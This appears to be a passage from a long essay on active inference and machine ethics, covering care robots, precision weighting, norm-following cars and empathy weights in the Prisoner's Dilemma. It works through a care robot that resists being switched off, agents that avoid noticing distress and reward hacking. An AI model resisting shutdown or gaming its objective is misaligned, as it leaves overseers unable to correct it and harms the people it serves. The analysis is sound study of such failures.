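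Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on the agent's model. The agent minimises H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m, rather than H(s), the entropy of its sensations, which is zero in a dark room because the sensations never vary. If the model gives darkness a probability of 0.3 at any moment, every moment in the room has a surprise of 1.2, so the agent will leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* goes further and calls the problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

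The answer works only if the 0.3 is a preference. If it were a forecast, it would soon rise to nearly 1 and the surprise would disappear. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the preference version of the answer, in which agents with prior preferences avoid dark rooms because a human doesn't expect to spend long in one, although a bat might.

Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this is circular. If he turns up to a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch, he can reinterpret it as an athletics meeting. But a theory that says agents reduce surprise has to explain where the right interpretation comes from without appealing to surprise again. Friston replies that evolution and learning select the model. He accepts that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist" is a tautology, and compares it to the one in natural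 selection. Such agents do exist, since some animals live in caves. Clark, the philosopher, thinks the principle is right but worries that it fits too many ways of life to explain a human mind in any detail.

The same point matters more in ethics. Friston and colleagues describe every organism, "from viruses to vegans", as a model of its environment. A virus that kills its host can satisfy the free energy principle as well as a vegan can.

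Another answer to the dark-room problem is that an agent that minimises expected free energy will leave the room out of curiosity, because gathering information reduces its errors in the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues gave this answer in *Curious Inferences*, a reply to the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, who had revived the problem in 2020. Sun and Firestone had objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which don't seem useful even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such things in detail, but they defend the free energy principle as a framework that generates testable hypotheses rather than one that can itself be tested.

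Curiosity gets an agent out of the room but doesn't make it kinder to the people it meets, as the widow's companion robot showed. Curiosity also fades as the agent learns its surroundings. Suppose a care robot's only preference is not to hear residents cry out, with 0.99 assigned to hearing no cry and 0.01 to hearing one. It hears a cry 10% of the time on the ward and never in a store cupboard. Once it has learned this, the ward scores 0.144 and the cupboard 0.010, where lower is better, so it goes to the cupboard. This satisfies its preference without reducing the residents' distress. Kiefer mentions a similar failure in a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it detects no mess, and so avoids looking at messy rooms.

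The designer could bring the robot back by choosing better preferences. For instance, if the robot preferred to see residents comfortable, it would have to leave the cupboard to see them. But the designer has to think of this too.

### Staying switched on

An agent with lasting preferences may also resist people who try to switch it off. The agent sums expected free energy over the time steps of a policy, so if it plans far ahead, it takes into account what it could no longer do once switched off.

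Suppose the robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to the state in which a resident gets help and 0.1 to the state in which she doesn't. It forecasts that she will get help with a probability of 0.95 each day if it keeps running and 0.5 if it doesn't. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest score. Ignoring ambiguity, each day adds 0.017 to the score if the robot is running and 0.511 if it isn't. Suppose also that resisting the staff who want to switch it off adds 3, once, because the robot prefers not to upset them. It will then let them switch it off if it plans up to six days ahead, but resist if it plans seven or more days ahead.

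The robot has no preference for its own survival. It protects itself because it is useful to the resident. AI researchers call this "instrumental convergence", the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means, such as self-preservation. An agent that maximised utility over the same period would have a similar incentive, but active inference can add a more direct one. The preferences it describes in living things are largely about staying alive, such as keeping the body at 37°C. If an engineer copied this by giving a robot a strong preference for a charged battery, the robot would have a reason to stay on even when it was no use to anyone.

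If the preferences were over observations, the designer would have to decide what, if anything, a switched-off robot observes. That decision could make the robot indifferent to being switched off, or make it resist even if it had to give up almost everything else it prefers.

More speculatively, a very intelligent agent might read about active inference, conclude that it is a free-energy minimiser, and put this identity ahead of the preferences its designers gave it. This shouldn't happen by itself in an agent whose preferences are stored separately from its beliefs, in C, because learning what kind of agent it is would change its beliefs but not the preferences it uses to score policies. It is more plausible in an agent whose beliefs about itself also serve as its goals.

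### Must an agent have something at stake?

All of this assumes that a number in C can be a preference. Kiefer doubts this when the agent is a computer program. He uses "deep alignment" to mean alignment at the level of motivation, which requires that an AI value something at all before we ask whether it values the right things.

Kiefer's argument starts from a difference between knowledge and desire. Almost any physical trace can store information, so it is easy to give a machine something like knowledge. Desires have to start movement from within. Kiefer argues that in living things they grow out of the body's constant random fluctuations, which its structure channels without suppressing. On his account, the uncertainty in an animal's beliefs is part of its physical state, and its mind can't be copied onto other hardware. Following other researchers, he calls this kind of processing "mortal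 computation", meaning that the software dies with the hardware.

A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations so that its transistors carry out the same code in the same way each time. Kiefer compares it to a sign made of burning letters. Light bulbs could spell the same message, and the fire could burn just as well in another shape. He concludes that a simulated agent has no motivation of its own, even if its program minimises free energy. He thinks this predicts failures such as reward hacking, in which an AI scores well in a way its designers didn't intend.

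Kiefer considers the objection that these failures may just come from crude goals. Human infants also manipulate their parents to satisfy simple wants. An AI with a richer goal, such as keeping many variables within a healthy range, might behave more sensibly and avoid its own destruction. Kiefer grants that such goals are probably more stable and somewhat harder to hack. But he thinks they don't solve the main problem, since the program is still a fixed law that an agent inside the simulation could have no reason to change.

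People's genes may give them fixed drives too. Kiefer answers that no part of a living thing's control system is unchangeable in principle. People alter their habits, and even innate fear responses can change lastingly. He accepts that people who decide to change themselves usually do so for the sake of something they already want, but thinks a drive towards variety also contributes.

He also accepts that, on his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He doesn't think this refutes the account, but it shows how little deep alignment guarantees. Agreement about particular values would need more, such as a similar scale of agency and a similar culture and history of learning. He says the charge that he has brought back the *élan vital*, or life force, may be rather accurate, though he means a general physical tendency towards novelty and not a special substance.

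Kiefer's paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiments, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the matter. For example, he mentions a suggestion that replacing a program's random number generator with a physical source of randomness would be a first step towards mortal computation. The agent's behaviour would be statistically the same after the change, so nobody could tell by watching it whether it had moved closer to caring about something.

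His argument about moral behaviour is weaker than his argument about motivation. He suggests that an agent which understands its actions, and has no deep-seated compulsion to take any particular one, would have something like the virtues that Aristotle and Zen Buddhism recommend. But some compulsions are worth having, and most people would want a nurse to be deeply unwilling to hurt a patient for fun. Having something at stake wouldn't give an agent this unwillingness either, since a hungry animal has a lot at stake and may still eat another animal alive.

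## What precision weighting changes in a moral choice

Two agents with the same preferences can still treat people differently if one ignores a warning the other takes seriously, or reaches the right conclusion but doesn't act on it. Active inference describes such differences in terms of precision, the inverse of uncertainty. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, paraphrase it as "How much do I trust this information" and note that every probability distribution in an agent's model has its own precision. The precisions of the evidence, the preferences and the policies matter most in a moral choice.

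### How far to trust the evidence

In models of continuous quantities, such as the position of an arm, evidence precision multiplies the prediction error. In discrete models, it is how sharply the A array maps each hidden state to particular observations.

Say the care robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a resident's shoulder is sore, and she winces when it touches her. If people with sore shoulders wince 80% of the time and other people 20%, the wince should raise its estimate to 31%. A robot that trusted faces too much, believing the figures were 95% and 5%, would raise its estimate to 68% and might refuse to lift people who were fine. A robot that thought faces were uninformative would keep its estimate at 10% and might lift her anyway.

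The precision of a wince is how reliable it is as evidence. Limanowski and colleagues stress that the agent has to estimate precision as well, and they call this "second-order inference". A designer can also fix the precision in advance.

Krupnik (2024), in *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, describes how giving prediction errors the wrong weight would affect a bacterium. Bacteria such as *E. coli* swim while conditions are improving and otherwise tumble in random directions. A bacterium that gave prediction errors too much weight would react to every chemical fluctuation, "all tumble and no swim", and one that gave them too little could end up somewhere noxious. The bacterium's receptors also adapt to a steady concentration, so they respond only to changes. That works well for finding food, but a care robot built the same way would stop responding to a resident's constant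 pain.

Sometimes an agent has to discount good evidence to move at all, as with the hand and the mug. Limanowski and colleagues add that the brain attenuates sensations it expects its own movements to cause. If engineers built this into a robot and extended it to hearing, the robot would give less weight to the cries it expected to cause, which are the ones it most needs to hear.

### Sharpening a preference

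A designer can change the precision of a preference by raising each preferred probability to a power k and rescaling so that they add up to 1 again:

P̃ₖ(o) = P̃(o)ᵏ / Σ P̃(o′)ᵏ

Any positive k keeps the agent's ranking of outcomes the same. A k above 1 strengthens its preference for the outcomes it already favours, relative to the rest. If k is 0, the agent prefers all outcomes equally and has no reason to avoid any of them.

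Precision weighting allows one value to dominate another. Suppose a resident is in the bathroom, uncomfortable but safe, and a robot can go in and help or wait outside. It prefers comfort to discomfort by 0.8 to 0.2, and privacy to intrusion by the same amount. If it is certain what each action will bring, both score 1.83 and it has no reason to choose either. Cubing the privacy preference and renormalising gives 0.985 to 0.015. With that change, going in scores 4.40 and waiting scores 1.62. Lower is better, so the robot waits. It still prefers her to be comfortable, and would help if it could do so without intruding. Cubing the comfort preference instead would send it in, and nothing in the mathematics determines which preference to cube.

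Sharpening all the preferences at once is riskier. Doubling the care robot's log preferences (k = 2) made it lift instead of asking first, as would any k above about 1.28. A designer who scaled up the preferences to make the robot more careful about injuries would also strengthen its preference against delay, and the robot would become less careful.

### Acting on the ranking

Policy precision, γ, multiplies the whole score, so it can't change which policy scores best. It affects how reliably the agent picks that policy. The usual rule is a softmax, which makes the probability of each policy proportional to an exponential of its score:

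P(π) ∝ exp(−γG(π))

With two policies, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores. The care robot gave lifting 0.247 and asking 0.155, a difference of about 0.092. At γ = 1, it asks with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.092), or only 52%, even though it ranked the actions correctly. The agent that van Oostrum and colleagues describe has no γ in its choice rule, which is equivalent to γ = 1. This explains how it could walk towards a loss it fully expected.

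The table shows the robot's choices at three values of γ, with the two preferences for "hurt" that the designer considered earlier. The chance of injury is calculated from the robot's own forecasts, 5% for lifting and 0.1% for asking.

| γ | Asks, "hurt" at 0.001 | Chance of injury | Asks, "hurt" at 0.01 | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2.4% | 49% | 2.6% |
| 16 | 81% | 1.0% | 31% | 3.5% |
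| 64 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 4% | 4.8% |

So raising γ protects the resident if the designer chose 0.001 but endangers her if the designer chose 0.01. Raising γ also amplifies the effect of factual mistakes. If the preference is 0.001 but the robot wrongly estimates the risk of lifting at 1%, it will lift 92% of the time at γ = 64.

Habit also has more influence when γ is low. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024) includes a habit term in the choice rule, which multiplies each policy's probability by how habitual it is, although the habits in that model are uniform. If the care robot's habit of lifting outweighed its habit of asking by nine to one, it would ask 11% of the time at γ = 1, 33% at γ = 16 and 98% at γ = 64. This is a bit like weakness of will in people, who may know that they should ask first and still act out of habit.

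Limanowski and colleagues report a simulation that separates failures of choice from failures of execution. A simulated arm had to point at whichever of three targets was highlighted. When sensory precision was too high, the arm moved fairly normally but had exaggerated reflexes in response to unexpected disturbances. When policy precision was too low, it couldn't settle on a target and stayed somewhere between them. The researchers also weakened the link between the part of the model that tracked the target and the part that planned hand positions. The arm then took a long time to change course whenever the target changed, but it eventually reached the new target. A care robot with that fault could register the word "stop" and keep lifting for several seconds.

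Some designers fix γ, and others let the agent update it. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* gives the rule γ = β₁/(β₀ − ⟨G⟩), where β₀ and β₁ are constants and ⟨G⟩ is the average score of the agent's actions, weighted by how likely it is to take them. As written, the rule raises γ when the average score rises. A higher score means worse prospects for the agent, so anyone reusing the rule should check the sign convention. With either sign, γ changes only in response to the agent's own scores, so if those scores leave out an injury to someone, the injury won't affect γ.

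Readers can also misunderstand the word "precision" when it is applied to action. In *Predictive Coding* (2021), "action precision" is a coefficient for how much the drawbacks of acting, such as the energy it takes to move, count against the benefits. Unlike a high γ, which makes a robot act firmly on its best plan, a high action precision may keep it from getting up to help. The γ that *Normative active inference* reports for its self-driving car is on a scale with a maximum of 0, so its values can't be compared with those in the table.

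### Confidence as a feeling

Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, propose that changes in policy precision work like affect. In their model, the agent infers its valence, the dimension of emotion that runs from unpleasant to pleasant, from how precise it expects its action model to be. They treat this expected precision as the agent's estimate of how well it is doing, and call the term that updates it "affective charge". A prediction error has a size but no sign, and affective charge supplies one by tracking whether the estimate is rising or falling. Because the agent keeps a running representation of its valence, it can also adjust its confidence before it acts.

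Hesp and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, which had to learn the context it was in and then learn again when the context reversed. They present this as a first step that shows the model is plausible, and leave fitting it to behaviour and brain responses for later work.

If feeling good about a plan is roughly a matter of growing confidence in it, the feeling is a poor guide to whether the plan is right. Suppose a burglar has learned that the houses on a certain street are empty on weekday mornings. Each break-in goes as he predicted, so he grows more confident and, on this theory, feels better. When the residents start working from home, his plans fail and his confidence drops. Throughout, his feelings depend on how well his model predicts events, and the residents' losses have no effect on them.

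An earlier theory has a similar problem. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) defines valence as the rate at which free energy falls. Valence is negative when sensations increasingly violate the agent's expectations, which makes the agent learn faster. The theory uses the rate at which valence changes to distinguish emotions such as hope, fear, disappointment and relief. This seems a reasonable design for learning. But suppose a robot arrives on a ward expecting to hear a cry 1% of the time, when the real figure is 10%. Its average surprise, measured against its forecasts, starts at about 0.47 and falls to 0.33 as it gets used to the ward. Its valence is positive while this happens, though the residents are crying as often as before.

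Some theories explain affect by how well an agent is reducing its prediction errors, while others base emotion on regulating the body. *Metacognitive Feelings* contrasts the two but considers them compatible. Krupnik in effect combines them by proposing that affect regulates people's confidence in their own abilities, and that this confidence in turn regulates the precision of the model that controls the body. On any of these accounts, an agent can still feel good while harming someone else.

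### Does ethical choice emerge from precision?

*NAEL* treats ethical reasoning as minimising uncertainty. Precision is the inverse of uncertainty, so using precision weighting in moral choices appeals to anyone who takes this view. There is also a good case for it, because people with good values often hurt each other by missing a warning, and an agent that learned which warnings to trust would miss fewer.

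The robot might lift two residents every day, a man and a woman. The man cries out in 50% of the lifts that hurt him and 45% of those that don't. The woman cries out in 60% of the lifts that hurt her and only 1% of the others. If 5% of each resident's lifts hurt, a cry from him raises the probability of pain to about 5.5%, and a cry from her raises it to 76%. A robot that had learned this would stop at once when she cried out. Most people would call that considerate, and it requires no change to the robot's preferences.

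*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) also offers some experimental support. It varies evidence precision and preferences separately in the same simulated agent. The agent forages on a six-by-six grid and dies if its hunger, thirst or oxygen reaches a lethal limit. Drinking puts it underwater, so relieving thirst depletes its oxygen. In one condition, the agent got more reliable signals about whichever need it estimated to be least satisfied. In another, it preferred food or water more strongly as its estimated hunger or thirst grew.

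Without either change, the agent survived for an average of 56% of a 120-step episode. Changing precision alone raised this to 83%, changing preferences alone to 67%, and changing both to 94%. The gain from preferences alone is uncertain because the test used only eleven layouts and the interval included a small loss. On 72 further layouts, both changes improved survival on average, and each helped more when combined with the other. The results did not support the prediction that stronger preferences would help most on difficult layouts.

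Stronger preferences also affected what the agent learned, because they affected where it went. It kept its needs further from the lethal limits, so it experienced fewer levels of need. Its model of its body was slightly better for the levels it visited and worse over the whole range. A care robot that stayed in a store cupboard to avoid hearing cries would likewise learn little about the people crying.

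The result for precision provides weaker support than it seems to. When Grimbly and colleagues raised the precision of the thirst signal, the simulated body sent more accurate thirst signals, so the agent had better information as well as more trust in it. Trusting an inaccurate signal more would not make it more accurate. Total precision was also fixed, so better evidence about thirst came with worse evidence about hunger and oxygen. A robot that divided its attention this way among residents would notice one person's pain at the expense of noticing others', and could neglect whole groups whose welfare was hard to measure. More basically, the needs were all the agent's own, and the researchers had decided that it should want food and water.

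Precision can therefore determine whether an agent hurts someone, but ethical choice doesn't emerge from it. Precision is a non-negative weight, so it can make a consideration count for more or for nothing, but it can't turn a preference for someone's distress into an aversion to it. If that distress isn't in the model, precision has nothing to multiply. A robot that liked hurting people would learn the same facts about the two residents and use the woman's cries to tell when it had succeeded.

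Even a well-meaning robot may learn the wrong precisions. If it uses van Oostrum and colleagues' counting rule, it attributes about 5.5% of each of the man's cries to pain and the rest to no pain, which raises its estimate of how often he cries out when nothing hurts. If it had misjudged him from the start, hearing more cries wouldn't correct the error. It would need other evidence that he was in pain, such as a nurse's examination.

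## Preferences that change with legal and social norms

Almost every agent so far has had one fixed set of preferences for all situations. People's preferences depend more on circumstances. A driver who hates crossing a solid line will still cross one to let an ambulance past. In *Normative active inference*, Axel Constant, Mahault Albarracin and Karl Friston give an agent "context-dependent preferences" so that it can do the same. The agent infers which norm applies, and this norm is the hidden context that selects the preferences it uses to score its actions. They think this mechanism could act as a "safety valve" that keeps an AI system's behaviour lawful from moment to moment.

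The agent's preferences, C, normally have one number for each observation. Here, C is a table with a column for each context. For example, someone may prefer ice cream to hot chocolate in summer and the reverse in winter. The table stays the same all year, and only the person's belief about the season changes. An agent that is unsure of the context weights each column by the probability it assigns to that context.

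### Three ways a law could change a choice

Constant, Albarracin and Friston take their account of law from economics, which treats people as rational agents who try to satisfy their preferences. They consider three ways a legal rule could influence such an agent and illustrate two of them with the example of someone buying a car.

- It could change the buyer's preferences. She wanted blacked-out windows, learns that they are illegal, and now prefers air conditioning. The researchers doubt that preferences shift this quickly. A teenager wouldn't start to prefer alcohol to chocolate on hearing that a new bill had lowered the drinking age.
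- It could change her beliefs. She still likes the windows, but a new tariff means that a car with them will probably arrive late, so she orders the air conditioning. The researchers find this conceivable but too inflexible, because she may have different preferences depending on whether the countries reach a trade agreement.
- It could change the context. For example, a firm with a limit on its greenhouse gas emissions can pursue profit until it reaches the limit, and a different ranking then guides what it does.

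They choose the third, partly because it doesn't require them to explain how law changes anyone's preferences or beliefs. However, the designer has to put the law in the model. A person can read about a new traffic law and start obeying it the same day, but an agent with no state for that law has no column of preferences to switch to.

### A car, a solid line and a siren

The simulated car starts in the left lane. It can move to a decision point, then across the centre line, and then into the right lane. It chooses ten times whether to stay or steer, and can plan four steps ahead.

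The agent's generative model has three state factors, or separate sets of hidden states: the car's location, whether the traffic rule tells it to stay in lane or lets it cross, and whether the situation is normal or an emergency. The agent receives four types of observation: its location, the line (solid or dashed), honking from other drivers, and a siren.

The car always observes its location correctly, and it sees the right kind of line at the decision point and while crossing. The siren is less reliable, since the car expects to hear one 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise. The car expects honking only if it crosses when it should have stayed.

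The car mildly prefers the right lane in normal conditions and prefers it much more strongly in an emergency. It dislikes honking equally in both cases and has no other preferences.

The car initially assigns a 12.5% probability to an emergency. By Bayes' rule, hearing one siren raises this to 50%. If the emergency continues, a second siren raises it to 87.5%.

Suppose that being in the right lane adds 1 to log preference in normal conditions and 6 in an emergency, and that being honked at subtracts 3. Before any siren, the expected gain from moving over is 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 6, or about 1.6. That is less than 3, so the car won't cross a solid line. After one siren the expected gain is 3.5, so it crosses. It crosses a dashed line in both cases, because nobody will honk.

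Constant, Albarracin and Friston ran the simulation under seven conditions. The last column gives γ, the policy precision, which they use to track the car's confidence in its choice.

| Condition | Line | Emergency | What the car does | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid | No | Drives to the decision point and stays in lane | Low |
| 2 | Solid | Yes | Crosses and gets honked at | Spikes as it crosses |
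| 3 | Dashed | No | Crosses | Low |
| 4 | Dashed | Yes | Crosses | Rises gradually |
| 5 | Solid, then dashed | No | Waits, then crosses once the line is dashed | Low |
| 6 | Solid, then dashed | Yes | Crosses the solid line quickly and gets honked at | Rises |
| 7 | Solid, then dashed | Starts partway through | Much like condition 6, but it stays unsure for longer | Rises later |

They interpret low γ as vigilance. Some doubt is useful because a car that was certain there was no emergency would ignore the siren. They suggest showing γ as a coloured light on the roof, so that other drivers at a junction could tell how sure the car was of its plan.

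γ may not measure doubt about the law, though. It is calculated from the average expected free energy of the car's policies, so it could also be low because all of them have poor expected outcomes. And a car that mistook a radio advert for a siren could display the same high-confidence colour as one that had heard a real ambulance.

The simulation is a proof of principle that the equations can produce the behaviour. The researchers set the numbers by hand, and the model doesn't learn from experience. They describe it as a bespoke "normative module" that a larger AI system could use for this kind of situation. A program with the single rule "cross if the line is dashed or you hear a siren" would make the same choices in all seven conditions. Active inference would have an advantage in less clear cases, where the siren is faint or crossing has more than one drawback.

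### What the car is trying to avoid

The car has no preference about crossing solid lines and stays behind one only because it expects to be honked at if it crosses. So only the emergency changes which preferences apply. The solid line instead changes the car's beliefs about what will happen, which is the second kind of influence that the researchers had rejected as too inflexible.

If the car learned that no other drivers are around to honk at three in the morning, it would cross solid lines at that hour whenever it preferred the other lane.

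Solid lines exist mainly to prevent crashes, and drivers make way for ambulances because a delay can kill a patient. The car's outcomes include neither harm, so it can't observe whether it has hit anyone or whether the ambulance got through. A cyclist in the right lane wouldn't change any of the scores, and the car would pull over into the cyclist when a siren sounded.

Constant, Albarracin and Friston accept that a car might cause a crash by yielding, but say the crash would be "expected and explainable" in light of what a legally rational human would have done. An explanation would be useful in court, but a reasonable human driver would also look before pulling over, and nothing in this model would make the car do so.

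A designer could make the car weigh injury directly by adding collisions as a fifth type of observation and giving the car a strong preference to avoid them in every context. In the example above, a car that is certain of an emergency gains 6 − 3 = 3 by crossing a solid line. If a collision carries a penalty of 50 and the car estimates a 10% chance of one, the expected penalty is 5, which is greater than the gain, so the car doesn't cross.

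### Where the cues get their authority

The line and the siren are deontic cues, observations that indicate which norm applies to an agent. The idea comes from *Regimes of Expectations* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2019), which presents a theory of social conformity meant to explain, among other things, why some people stop at a red light at 4 a.m. when nobody is around.

Part of their answer is that it takes a lot of effort to work out what everyone else would expect you to do, and the light saves you the trouble. In their model, a cue affects the choice of action directly, without first changing any beliefs about hidden states. Leaving out a constant, the rule is:

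ln P(π|o) = ln P(o|π) + ln P(π)

The last term comes from the policy's expected free energy. The term before it, called deontic value, is how strongly the agent associates the cue with that policy. If a pedestrian's own scores favour crossing by 2 and she ignores the light, she crosses 88% of the time. If she instead associates a red light with waiting 20 times as strongly as with crossing, she crosses only 27% of the time. The danger is the same in both cases, and at 4 a.m. there may be none.

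The car's cues affect its actions less directly, because the siren changes what the car believes about the context and its preferences then determine what it does. This takes more work, but it lets the designer specify how heavily to weigh an emergency against the rule not to cross a solid line.

*Regimes of Expectations* also describes how something becomes a deontic cue. People act on it repeatedly, and newcomers learn what to do from the traces those actions leave in the shared environment. The model represents these traces as counts. If ten people walk past a stop sign, the share who stop falls to 99% if a thousand had stopped before, but to half if only ten had. The cue also has to be hard for any individual to change. If pedestrians could turn a traffic light green whenever they wanted to cross, it would have little influence on them.

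This theory has been tested less than the car. The researchers call it "purely theoretical" and say it needs experiments and simulations. They do cite some findings that fit it, including one that people were more likely to go along with a majority when it was large enough and they doubted their own ability.

### Can norms stand in for knowledge of harm?

There is a good case that legal and social norms can supply knowledge of harm that an agent lacks. A driver can't see the patient in the ambulance, and a self-driving car can't safely learn about head-on collisions from experience. Traffic rules contain lessons from crashes that neither of them witnessed. A solid line often marks a stretch where drivers can't see far enough ahead to overtake, and a car that obeys it can avoid a crash without knowing what a crash is. Most human drivers also rely on such rules without thinking about why each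 line is there.

Norms also make people easier to predict, which itself prevents accidents. It doesn't much matter which side of the road people drive on as long as they all choose the same one. Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, discuss the idea that people feel pressure to follow norms because doing so reduces social prediction errors. They think this pressure helps create spontaneous order, but also describe it as intrinsically fragile. One weakness seems to be that someone who conforms only to be predictable has no reason to keep a promise once everyone expects them to break it.

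A bigger problem is that some norms are harmful. The signs that reserved seats for white passengers on segregated buses were deontic cues, or signals of what people were expected to do, and each passenger who obeyed strengthened them. The counts would record where people sat but not what it was like to have to stand, and the few passengers who refused to move would hardly have changed those counts.

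*Normative active inference* suggests that agents could adjust their preferences to local custom. For example, an agent might ignore red pedestrian lights on an empty street in France but obey them in Germany. Following custom seems harmless in that case, but a driving agent that did so in a city where drivers rarely stop for people on crossings would be no safer than one that copied the prison guards.

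Norms also don't cover every new situation. A man driving his badly injured daughter to hospital in the family car might flash his headlights and honk continuously. He has no siren, and the simulated car interprets horns only as a sign that it is crossing where it shouldn't, so it has no good reason to infer an emergency. A driver who understood why people make way for ambulances would probably move over for him too.

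An agent whose preferences change with social cues can follow its norms correctly and still fail to prevent harm. *Active Inference for Ethical Decision-Making in Socially Assistive Robotics* (Alfieri and Raffa, 2024) applies active inference to robots that help people through social interaction, and such robots would encounter many of these cues. Suppose a care robot prefers to respect a resident's privacy when there is a "do not disturb" sign on her door, and prefers to help when she rings her bell. One night she puts up the sign, falls, and can't reach the bell. The robot infers that she wants privacy and stays outside, and she is still on the floor in the morning.

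Cues can also be false. Someone in a hurry could play a recording of a siren to clear the lane ahead. The simulated car estimates that half of the sirens it detects at the start of a drive are false alarms. The designer could make it wait for a second siren, but then it would be slower to let real ambulances past. Having it check the mirror for an ambulance would be better, since a recording can't imitate the sight of one.

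### Testing agents on ordered norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a harder test than the driving simulation. It presents 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing fewer. A robot on a grid has to reach a goal and may be able to pull levers or push people on the way. A "morality chain" ranks the norms it should follow. The scoring weights higher-ranked norms so heavily that a small improvement on one counts for more than perfect obedience to all the norms below it.

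In one dilemma, five people will die if the robot does nothing. If it pulls a lever three others will die instead, and if it pushes a bystander onto the track only he will. The relevant norms are to avoid personally harming anyone and to minimise deaths. With the weights that Rosen and colleagues give, 200 for the higher norm and 1 for the lower, the scores out of 1 are:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
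|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In the first ranking, letting two more people die lowers the robot's score by only 0.002, so the robot can score almost perfectly even when a lot of harm occurs. Because the ranking is strict, it also can't represent dilemmas where two norms are equally important.

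An active-inference agent could in principle take this test, since the robot has six possible actions and a designer could turn the ranked norms into preferences. But Rosen and colleagues didn't test one. They compared an agent that acted at random with four that used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. The best performer in every scenario they report was an agent whose reward they reduced whenever it violated a norm. In one dilemma involving self-sacrifice, it scored 0.996, compared with 0.192 for an agent rewarded only for the task. But the random agent scored 0.955, so a high score there isn't much evidence of moral reasoning.

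The benchmark would also need changes to test context-dependent preferences. The researchers choose the ranking for each test, so the agent doesn't have to work out which norm applies from a cue such as a siren. It doesn't have to detect harm either, because its observations include a flag showing whether each character has come to harm.

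## Giving weight to another agent's outcomes

The simulated car made way for an ambulance without any stake in whether the patient lived. A designer could give it one by putting the patient's outcomes into its score. Mahault Albarracin, who worked on the car, has since helped to build agents that score actions in this way. Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, use an empathy weight λ, a number between 0 and 1:

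G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other

G_self is the score of an action for the agent itself, and G_other is the agent's estimate of how the same action would score for its partner. Lower scores are better. When the weight λ is 0, the agent considers only itself. When λ is 1, it considers only its partner, and at 0.5 it counts the two equally.

### Predicting someone and caring about them

"Empathy" can mean working out what someone else thinks, sharing what they feel, or wanting them to be well. Albarracin and colleagues note that people can have one of these without the others. A skilled bully, for example, knows what will upset his victim.

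Some robots that people call empathic only make predictions. Columbia Engineering's *Columbia engineers built basic empathy into a robot* describes one that watched another robot from above for two hours. The second robot drove towards any green circle it could see, but a large red box hid some circles from its view. The observer then predicted the second robot's movements correctly 98 times out of 100, without being told about the box. If the second robot had been heading for a hole in the floor, the observer might have predicted the fall, but it would have had no reason to help. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) warns that empathy alone doesn't guarantee benevolence, because a competitor can also profit from a good model of its opponent.

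Albarracin and colleagues' agents use a separate module to predict their partner's moves. It starts from the assumption that the partner only wants points for itself. During the game, the module estimates the partner's λ, how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how much it reciprocates, and how consistently it acts. The module keeps many guesses about these traits and gives more weight to those that predicted the partner's moves well. While the guesses disagree, the agent relies more on its starting assumption.

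The agent also gets a bonus for actions that would help it learn more about the partner's λ. The agent's own λ doesn't multiply this bonus, so even an agent that doesn't care about its partner has a reason to find out how kind the partner is.

### When caring changes the choice

Albarracin and colleagues tested their agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

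| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 points each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, but two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

How large does λ have to be before an agent cooperates? Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p. The agent expects 3p points if it cooperates and 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, if it defects. Cooperating therefore costs it p + 1 points. The partner expects 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p, if the agent cooperates, and 1 − p if it defects. The agent's cooperation is therefore worth 4 − p points to the partner. Weighting the partner's gain by λ and the agent's cost by 1 − λ gives the overall advantage of cooperating:

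λ(4 − p) − (1 − λ)(p + 1) = 5λ − p − 1

The agent cooperates when λ is greater than (p + 1)/5. If the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, p is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Cooperating then lowers the agent's expected score by 1.5 points and raises the partner's by 3.5. An agent with λ = 0.4 counts the loss as 0.9 and the gain as 1.4, so it cooperates. With λ = 0.2, the loss counts as 1.2 and the gain as 0.7, so the agent defects.

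The threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. An agent that cares mildly about its partner, with λ = 0.3, will therefore cooperate with a partner it expects to defect but defect against one it expects to cooperate. This happens because the agent gains 2 points and its partner loses 3 when it defects against a cooperator, whereas it gains only 1 and its partner loses 4 when it defects against a defector.

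The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Albarracin and colleagues tried a version in which mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1. The same derivation then gives a threshold of one third, whatever the partner does. A λ that is high enough in one situation may therefore be too low in another.

### A hundred rounds

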